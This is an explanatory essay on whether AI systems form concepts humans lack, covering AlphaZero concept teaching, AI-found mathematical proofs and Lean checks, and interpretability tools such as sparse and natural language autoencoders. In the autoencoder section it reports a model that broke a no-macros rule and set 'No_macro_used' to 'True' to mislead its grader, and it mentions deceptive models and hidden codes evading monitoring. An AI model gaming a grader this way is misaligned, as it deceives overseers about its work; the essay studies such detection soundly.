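A well-known sketch combines the two expectations. In a 2019 post about the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, Evan Hubinger presented a curve of how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. The curve is a conjecture, not fitted to data. It starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. It falls for somewhat stronger models, which have only confused versions of the concepts they need, then rises as models approach human ability and their concepts become clear and familiar. Beyond that point it falls again, as models develop better concepts that people don't have.

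The vision results partly match this curve. Resemblance to people was low for BagNet33, highest for DenseNet121 and low again for ConvNext, and predictions of neurons also improved before they got worse. But these studies measured resemblance, not how easily people can understand a model. The later fall also does not show that the networks had found better concepts than ours, since their reliance on backgrounds suggests simpler and more fragile ones. For language models, the closest match to the curve's rise is the growing agreement about near neighbours. Koepke's newer results show that agreement levelling off rather than falling, as the curve predicts it would. Looking inside individual models with interpretability tools is a more direct test of how readable they are.

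Del Rivo doubts that one curve fits every kind of concept. The essay gives three reasons to expect alien concepts. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people use only the one that suited their needs. Other concepts may be more useful for a given task. Or the world may be very different from how people describe it, so that better models of it move further from ours. New concepts can also take more work to use, as when calculating the path of a cannonball with quantum mechanics instead of Newton's laws, although some advanced ideas in mathematics make hard problems easy.

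For everyday things such as dogs and tables, Del Rivo thinks the final fall is unlikely. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better features for the task than the ones people use. The vision results don't refute this, because a network that relies on backgrounds has not learned to pick out dogs reliably. They do show that a network can score highly on a standard test without having learned to do so.

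Concepts that depend on a purpose are less likely to converge. For example, a piece of wood can be a pawn only because someone invented chess. A system with its own goals might invent many concepts that people have no reason to form. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do well on many tasks, and accept that a specialised system might use effective representations "detached from reality".

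Del Rivo thinks AI is very likely to form alien concepts in fundamental physics and mathematics. People have replaced their own theories in those fields many times since ancient Greece, while their concept of a dog has hardly changed. The studies by Huh, Gröger and Koepke can't test this prediction, because they compare models on photographs, captions and recordings of everyday scenes. Del Rivo compares a machine with such concepts to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work, though enough years of teaching could close that gap.

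## Can people learn what a machine discovered first?

Chess is a good subject for testing how much people can be taught about a machine's discoveries. Programs have outplayed the best people for decades, human knowledge of the game is recorded in centuries of books, and a strong program can check a player's answers. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is especially useful because it learned by playing against itself, without using human games.

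AlphaZero still learned many human chess concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the network's representations corresponded strongly to these concepts, although it had none of them when training began. But they looked mainly for concepts that people already had, so their method could not reveal what else AlphaZero had learned.

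In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that machines have and people do not, the set M − H. They also asked whether the world's best players could learn them.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and assume each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They are interested in the concepts behind plans, which unfold over several moves.

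They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger version knew about those positions, it had probably learned late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. If z⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ for those after t moves of a worse one, the concept's direction v has to satisfy

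v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every t.

In other words, the concept should be at least as present throughout the good plan as in the bad one. (For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.) Many directions satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which sets most of them to zero. Setting every entry to zero would also satisfy the conditions and give the smallest total, so a working version must also require a minimum difference between the two plans in how present the concept is.

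Suppose there are only three activations and the minimum difference is 1. Subtracting the bad line's activations from the good line's gives (2, 0, 1) after one move and (−1, 0, 2) after two. The smallest v that works is (0.2, 0, 0.6), which gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for the first move and −0.2 + 1.2 = 1 for the second. The middle activation is the same in both lines, so its weight is 0. The real layers had up to 16,384 activations.

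Most of the directions found this way were of little use, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions that illustrated it and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that picked the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues report, students improved much more than they did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This training brought them to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

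The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both sets of games through the network and, for each set, found the main directions in which the activations varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, however many of the main directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

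"Absent from human games" therefore means that human games don't produce the relevant activations as fully as AlphaZero's do. This statistical claim is weaker than saying that no player has ever had the idea. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, so the two overlap heavily.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to solve one set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried to solve a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described any of the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

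| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If it measures variation between concepts, it should be at least 0.3, given a total gain of 11 puzzles with scores rising on eight concepts and falling on two. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence would be much weaker than the reported figures suggest.

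The lack of a control group matters more, because no players attempted the second set without the lessons or after lessons on something else. The second set may have been slightly easier by chance, and seeing a dozen surprising solutions might prompt any strong player to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they doubt the second because players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A comparison group that studied equally surprising positions illustrating other concepts would help test both explanations.

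People can understand the individual plans once someone explains them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

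It is harder to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The researchers offer rough descriptions, such as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and admit that these may not capture the concept. The players may have learned either to recognise something that nobody can yet state, as people often do with a style of painting, or to use several separate tricks. Twelve or so answers per player are not enough to tell which.

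Schut, Tomašev and colleagues concluded in their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that this knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The published version more cautiously calls the study a proof of concept. Even the earlier conclusion could apply only to concepts that passed the filters. Each of those concepts fit a single direction in AlphaZero's activations, and a weaker network had already learned it from examples. If AlphaZero has concepts that are much harder to teach, this method would have discarded them.

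### Learning from the games themselves

Players had already been learning from strong programs without these methods. Schut and colleagues cite a book by Sadler and Regan, who studied AlphaZero's games by hand and described patterns in its play, such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to rate each move against the program's own choice. After such programs appeared, professionals made significantly better moves. They also played new moves more often, and these were more closely linked to good play than new moves had been in the past.

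This is stronger evidence of a real change than the results from four grandmasters, because it covers more players and games. But it is weaker evidence about the cause, since nobody assigned players to train with or without a program. It also doesn't show whether players understand the moves or only imitate them, because a professional can memorise a program's reply to a common opening without knowing why it works. The increase in new moves is some evidence that players weren't just copying older games, although they could have copied the new moves from a program.

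### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters in Schut's study could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. The researchers suggested letting players try a move and see how the program would respond. A language model could also discuss the idea in words.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a branch of interpretability. In agentic interpretability, the model helps a person understand it over a long conversation, whereas traditional methods inspect a model from outside. The model tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and chooses its next explanation or exercise accordingly. Meanwhile, the person comes to understand better how the model works.

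In a hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model notices that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a new concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. Kim and colleagues take the idea of setting puzzles at that level from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

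A conversation can also leave someone with a false sense of understanding. Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student has understood, so a pleasant explanation is not enough. The natural test, which Schut's team used, is whether the person can apply the concept to new cases. Suppose a player has to say whether super_chess_37 applies in each of 20 new positions, half of which contain it. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The correct answers should come from the model's activations or its play. If they came from the explanation, a person who had learned a wrong explanation would still score well.

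Such experiments are hard to repeat because each student will ask different questions and get different answers from the model. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-in students where possible, but a concept that another model picks up easily may still be difficult for a person. They also accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could hide information from its student. For high-stakes safety checks, they prefer methods that inspect the model directly. They also propose combining the two approaches, with researchers altering a model's internal workings during the conversation and checking whether its explanations still fit what happens.

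### A conjecture that nearly everyone believed

In mathematics, people have recently had to learn from machines, though no one had planned to teach them this way. The clearest success concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane.

Erdős used a square grid and picked a distance that occurs in it unusually often. In a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 8 neighbours at distance √5, 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. Here 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra suitable prime doubles the count. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 turns the last of these distances into 1. Using more primes gives each point more neighbours at the chosen distance but requires a much bigger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement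 could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one designed for mathematics, and nine mathematicians published their own account of the proof on the same day. In that account, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof and then comment on it individually.

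The grid points correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with a series of richer number systems, in which each number corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates and f grows along the series. In the systems it chose, a number whose size is 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Keeping only one coordinate projects the points onto an ordinary plane. Two points that differ by such a number then land exactly one unit apart, and no two points land in the same place. The planar arrangement is a shadow of an object with very many dimensions, and mathematicians can prove what the shadow looks like without picturing the object.

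The numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially with f. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there are n = 100^f points and 110^f pairs. The number of pairs is then about n^1.02 for every f, because ln 110 / ln 100 is about 1.02. A fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. The hard part is finding number systems where the second base stays larger than the first. The model found them in class field towers, which number theorists had studied for other reasons.

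The simplified proof gives only a tiny gain. Its exponent is about 1 + 6×10⁻³⁸, so n would need roughly 5×10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. But people quickly began to improve on it. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists an explicit bound by Will Sawin, an online discussion of the best exponent and an optimised numerical version, all from the first three weeks.

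### Why people had missed it

Alon and colleagues clearly understood the proof. Sawin found that a single prime was enough where the model had used many, and the nine concluded that this part of its argument was unnecessarily subtle. He also examined whether the idea would solve two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about points in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. Victor Wang notes that the complete argument takes a few pages for someone with a term or two of graduate algebraic number theory. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

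Sawin also explains why experts would have given up. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and use more and more primes. This gives almost exactly Erdős's result for every system, so nothing suggests that a series of different systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. Thomas Bloom adds that a mathematician would have had to doubt a conjecture that Erdős believed for decades, spend a long time on an unpromising construction and know the right parts of number theory.

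Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, based on the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible lists. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample and the next to generalise the grid. Sawin proposed another hint, to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than for some human proofs in the same field. His measure also gives a rough idea of how far a machine's result lies from what experts already know, and by that standard this one was close.

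Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and believes that a group with the same expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Hindsight can easily make this seem more likely than it was, as Tsimerman warns about completed proofs in general. Wood also points out that we can't tell from one success how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

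Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches anything new about the problem. The proof shows that number theory has more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected, but it supplies no new geometric tools. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work in both fields. People have therefore verified and understood the result, although they had overlooked the idea that the model found.

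### Navier–Stokes: the theorem and the paper

Later results have been much harder for people to absorb. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI says its system proved that it can. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

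According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents (copies of the model working together) reached their solution after about 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. At the reading speed used earlier for Chinchilla's training data, a person would need more than 2,000 years to read all that text, although much of it was presumably false starts.

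Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for software to check every step. If the software accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that this theorem is the one they care about.

News reports differed on what had been established. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled in its headline, though its summary mentioned controversy. TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem* said that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted the claim. It also said that the Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers awarding a prize. A Lean check can take hours, while acceptance by mathematicians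 takes years, so the reports could both be right about different stages of the process.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's written paper and its Lean code contain different arguments. They show how this can happen using the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the user's argument was wrong.

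In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a pressure term and prove them in substantially different ways. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check supports the theorem but doesn't test the paper's own reasoning, so mathematicians should referee the paper like any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that no algorithm can guarantee faithful translations of all mathematical writing, but people can still compare one paper with one program.

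Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof nearly two months after its release. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved since 2000. There is good evidence that the theorem is true, but the written argument still needs ordinary review, and experts had not yet absorbed its ideas.

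### Proofs that arrive faster than explanations

The same backlog is building up elsewhere. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Lean proofs for all of them would show which theorems are true, but somebody would still have to read hundreds of papers to find out which contain useful ideas.

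Some groups now treat explaining these results as a separate job. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a group of specialists agreed to verify and explain OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain problems take to solve. Two of them helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. A mathematical advisory panel set up by OpenAI has also recommended paying experts to analyse new results.

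OpenAI said in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the theorem in the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem. But they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

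A proof of that length may still be within human comprehension. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. People can also follow any single step of a Lean proof, but they lack an explanation at a more useful level than single steps. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish ideas that people can grasp once they see them from distinctions that people cannot represent at all. The unit distance proof belongs to the first group, and it is too early to place the longer proofs in either.

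In the most recent example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he does not yet fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct. But in late November, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the theorem in the Lean file matches the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had reported a similar check of the second Navier–Stokes paper, in which a fluid breaks down with no outside force, that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted on the same day as the announcement. That proof also depended on a numerical certificate they had not released.

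Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, who teaches his students that understanding is the goal, defended him, arguing that other people could now start working on the explanation. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so a proof would be valuable mainly for its ideas. Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly, and he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler proof.

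## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words?

Mathematicians who struggle with a machine's proof can at least study its text, but the activations that produced it are only lists of numbers. For language models, the obvious alternative is to read the reasoning they write before answering, though OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models.

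A model's written reasoning can also leave out why it did something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training exercise in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was told not to use macros (reusable shortcuts in a program). The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Nothing in its output explained why, but a translation of its activations into English described the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

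Misleading a grader is a familiar idea, so the concept was unspoken but not alien. Whether such translations could also reveal alien concepts depends on how much of the activations they capture and what they miss.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The method assumes that the model stores its features in superposition, with overlapping directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoder and the decoder as

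f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations and f is a much longer list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary. The encoder calculates the strengths, and the rule σ sets most of them to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the standard design, in which σ is ReLU. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The two b terms are fixed adjustments.

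Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many entries at once. In one common version, the penalty is a constant, λ, times the number of entries with a strength above zero. Another version needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest strengths.

The size of λ affects which concepts a model appears to have. Suppose there are only two activations, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for recipes and (0.6, 0.8) for French recipes. A text produces the activations (3, 4.2). The first two entries reproduce this exactly, at strengths 3 and 4.2, so their loss is just the penalty of 2λ. The third entry alone, at strength 5.16, gives about (3.10, 4.13), so its loss is a squared error of 0.0144 plus λ. If λ is 0.1, the single entry has the lower loss,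 at 0.114 against 0.2. If λ is 0.01, the pair has the lower loss, at 0.02 against 0.024. A researcher would therefore count one concept or two in the same model, depending on the choice of λ. The size of the dictionary also matters. Engels and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and others, who found that larger dictionaries contain both new features and finer versions of the features in smaller ones.

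This training does not attach words to the entries. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that tools of this kind "don't speak for themselves". A person or a language model has to look at the texts in which an entry is strongest and propose a label, such as "legal documents in French". Engels and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write the labels. To test each label, they gave Llama only the label and asked it to predict whether the entry would be active in other texts. They used 70 texts in which the entry was active, spread evenly from weak to strong, and 50 in which it was not.

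A good score shows that the label describes when a feature is active, but the feature may have little effect on what the model does. Brake lights come on whenever a driver brakes, but removing the bulbs would not affect the braking. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others on formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules), in which features matched readable properties of the input but had limited causal effect on the model's computation. The results also depended heavily on how Menon's team trained the autoencoder. A readable label is therefore weak evidence about how a model works until researchers alter the feature and see what changes.

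### The unexplained remainder

Researchers often judge a reconstruction by the share of variance it explains, which is 0% if it is no better than always guessing the average activations and 100% if it is perfect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) reported that its autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Such figures can understate the effect on a model's performance. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. They also found that the reconstruction error fell towards a floor above zero as dictionaries grew, so bigger dictionaries alone might never capture everything.

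Engels and colleagues studied the part that dictionaries miss, which researchers call dark matter. They used hundreds of sparse autoencoders for three open language models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family. For each autoencoder, they fitted the linear formula that best predicted the error from the original activations. It typically predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72%. This suggests that the dictionaries mostly miss certain groups of directions rather than making small mistakes everywhere. Large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same words as small ones.

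The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that a bigger dictionary would contain. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly the same size however large the dictionary was, as long as the number of active entries didn't change. In other layers it shrank a little.

Engels's team trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part to find out what it contained. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on the labelling test. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the unpredictable part is not just harmless noise. A slower, more thorough method of choosing entries reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly affected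 the unpredictable part.

This remainder is a natural place to look for alien concepts, but it also has more ordinary explanations. One is that a dictionary of single directions suits only some representations. In earlier work, Engels and others found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle to calculate, for example, which day comes four days after Friday. A circle needs two coordinates that work together, so a dictionary with one entry per day would miss the arrangement, even though people can easily understand it.

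The autoencoder itself may also produce part of the remainder. The error is the difference between the activations and the autoencoder's output, so it includes any mistake in that output. Engels and colleagues could predict half of the persistent part of the error from the output alone, but they warn that this figure may partly reflect how they defined the error.

A model's computation can also be described without a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that it can be described as sparsely with some of the model's ordinary neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If very different sets of units can describe the same computation equally compactly, a dictionary entry that nobody can label may reflect the choice of dictionary more than the model itself.

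### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Slava Chalnev and a team at Anthropic invented the method independently. In the Anthropic version it works as follows:

1. Researchers make two copies of the model they want to study.
2. They insert one list of activations into the first copy, in the place where a word would normally go, and the copy writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
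3. The second copy, which has fewer layers, receives only the description and produces a new list of activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the new list closer to the original.

The second copy never receives the original activations. Anything it recovers about a particular list must therefore have passed through the text, apart from what it could guess about activations in general. For this reason, the accuracy of the rebuilt list measures how much the text carried. With h for the original activations, ĥ for the rebuilt ones and h̄ for the average, the share of variance explained is

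1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of texts, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. After the full training, scores across their models were between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 powerful chips.

At a score of 0.7, the typical error is still √0.3, or 55%, of what it would be if the second copy ignored the text and always gave the average, because the formula uses squared distances. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the descriptions contain much more useful information. In a classification test based on the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training.

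However, language may be able to express more than the score indicates. The descriptions were short, and the scores were still rising slowly, by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled.

The two copies could in theory develop a private code, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than clear writing. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept improving. Starting with ordinary summaries and penalizing text that drifted too far from normal prevented this. To check for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text.

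That meaning is not always accurate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage didn't include. False details were common and did not become rarer with training, although most were related to the topic. Deleting true claims from a description reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones did, and deleting false but relevant claims reduced it more than deleting unrelated ones. The chronicle was wrong but still identified the dynasty, which would explain how a partly false description can produce fairly accurate activations. Fraser-Taliente's team advises readers to trust general themes, and details that recur over several words, more than single claims.

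Descriptions used in this way have led to facts that people could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user might be a Russian speaker, even before the only obvious clue, the word "vodka", appeared. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

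Editing the descriptions can also change what the model writes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, and had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's own. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Still, the description had captured something that affected what the model wrote next.

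### J-space

The Jacobian lens starts from a model's effect on its own later output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Suppose somebody nudges one activation slightly. The nudge changes the activations in the final layer, and therefore the probability of each word. The Jacobian is a table of these effects for every activation. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee's team averaged it over 1,000 texts and many positions in each:

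J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h stands for the activations in the layer under study and h_final for those in the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The lens then calculates

softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The model's table W_U converts final activations into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts picks out activations that tend to lead to a word in general, not just in one sentence.

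In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the answer changed to "Rugby".

The lens gives each token a direction. J-space consists of the activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. In the layers where the lens works well, about 25 directions are typically active at once. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To isolate how the model represented individual concepts, Gurnee's team recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. J-space typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in what remained.

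That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers repeated the experiment with sports and other categories, using only the part of each concept inside J-space, and the substitute appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong change outside J-space had this effect in only 5% of trials.

Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on questions that required two steps of unspoken reasoning, almost to zero in the strongest version of the intervention, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Anthropic adds that the model does not need J-space to speak fluently, recall simple facts or use correct grammar. Most of these measurements come from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

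One of the experiments shows why we can't conclude that 90% of a model's internal state is beyond words. Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear near the top of the lens at any point in the passage. When it was asked instead which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. The model used the distinction both times, but only the second question brought its name into J-space. Sparse autoencoders provide similar evidence, since the features they find outside J-space are mostly about grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe.

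The two tools therefore produce very different figures for how much can be put into words. A description can cover a text's style, an unclosed bracket or the language of its author, whether or not these are likely to appear in the model's output, and such descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance. J-space contains only what is ready to influence the model's words. The measurements also come from different layers and partly different models, so one figure can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. The lens is also incomplete, because it has directions only for single tokens, although many concepts take several, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

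Variance is a poor measure of importance. J-space accounts for a small share of the variance but is essential to some kinds of reasoning, so the 20% to 40% that the descriptions fail to capture might matter a great deal or very little.

### Do familiar results mean familiar models?

All of these tools have found mostly familiar concepts, but Pierucci and colleagues do not take this as evidence that models contain little else. They call it a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe. A network could organise information in enormously many ways, yet researchers keep finding distinctions they already know.

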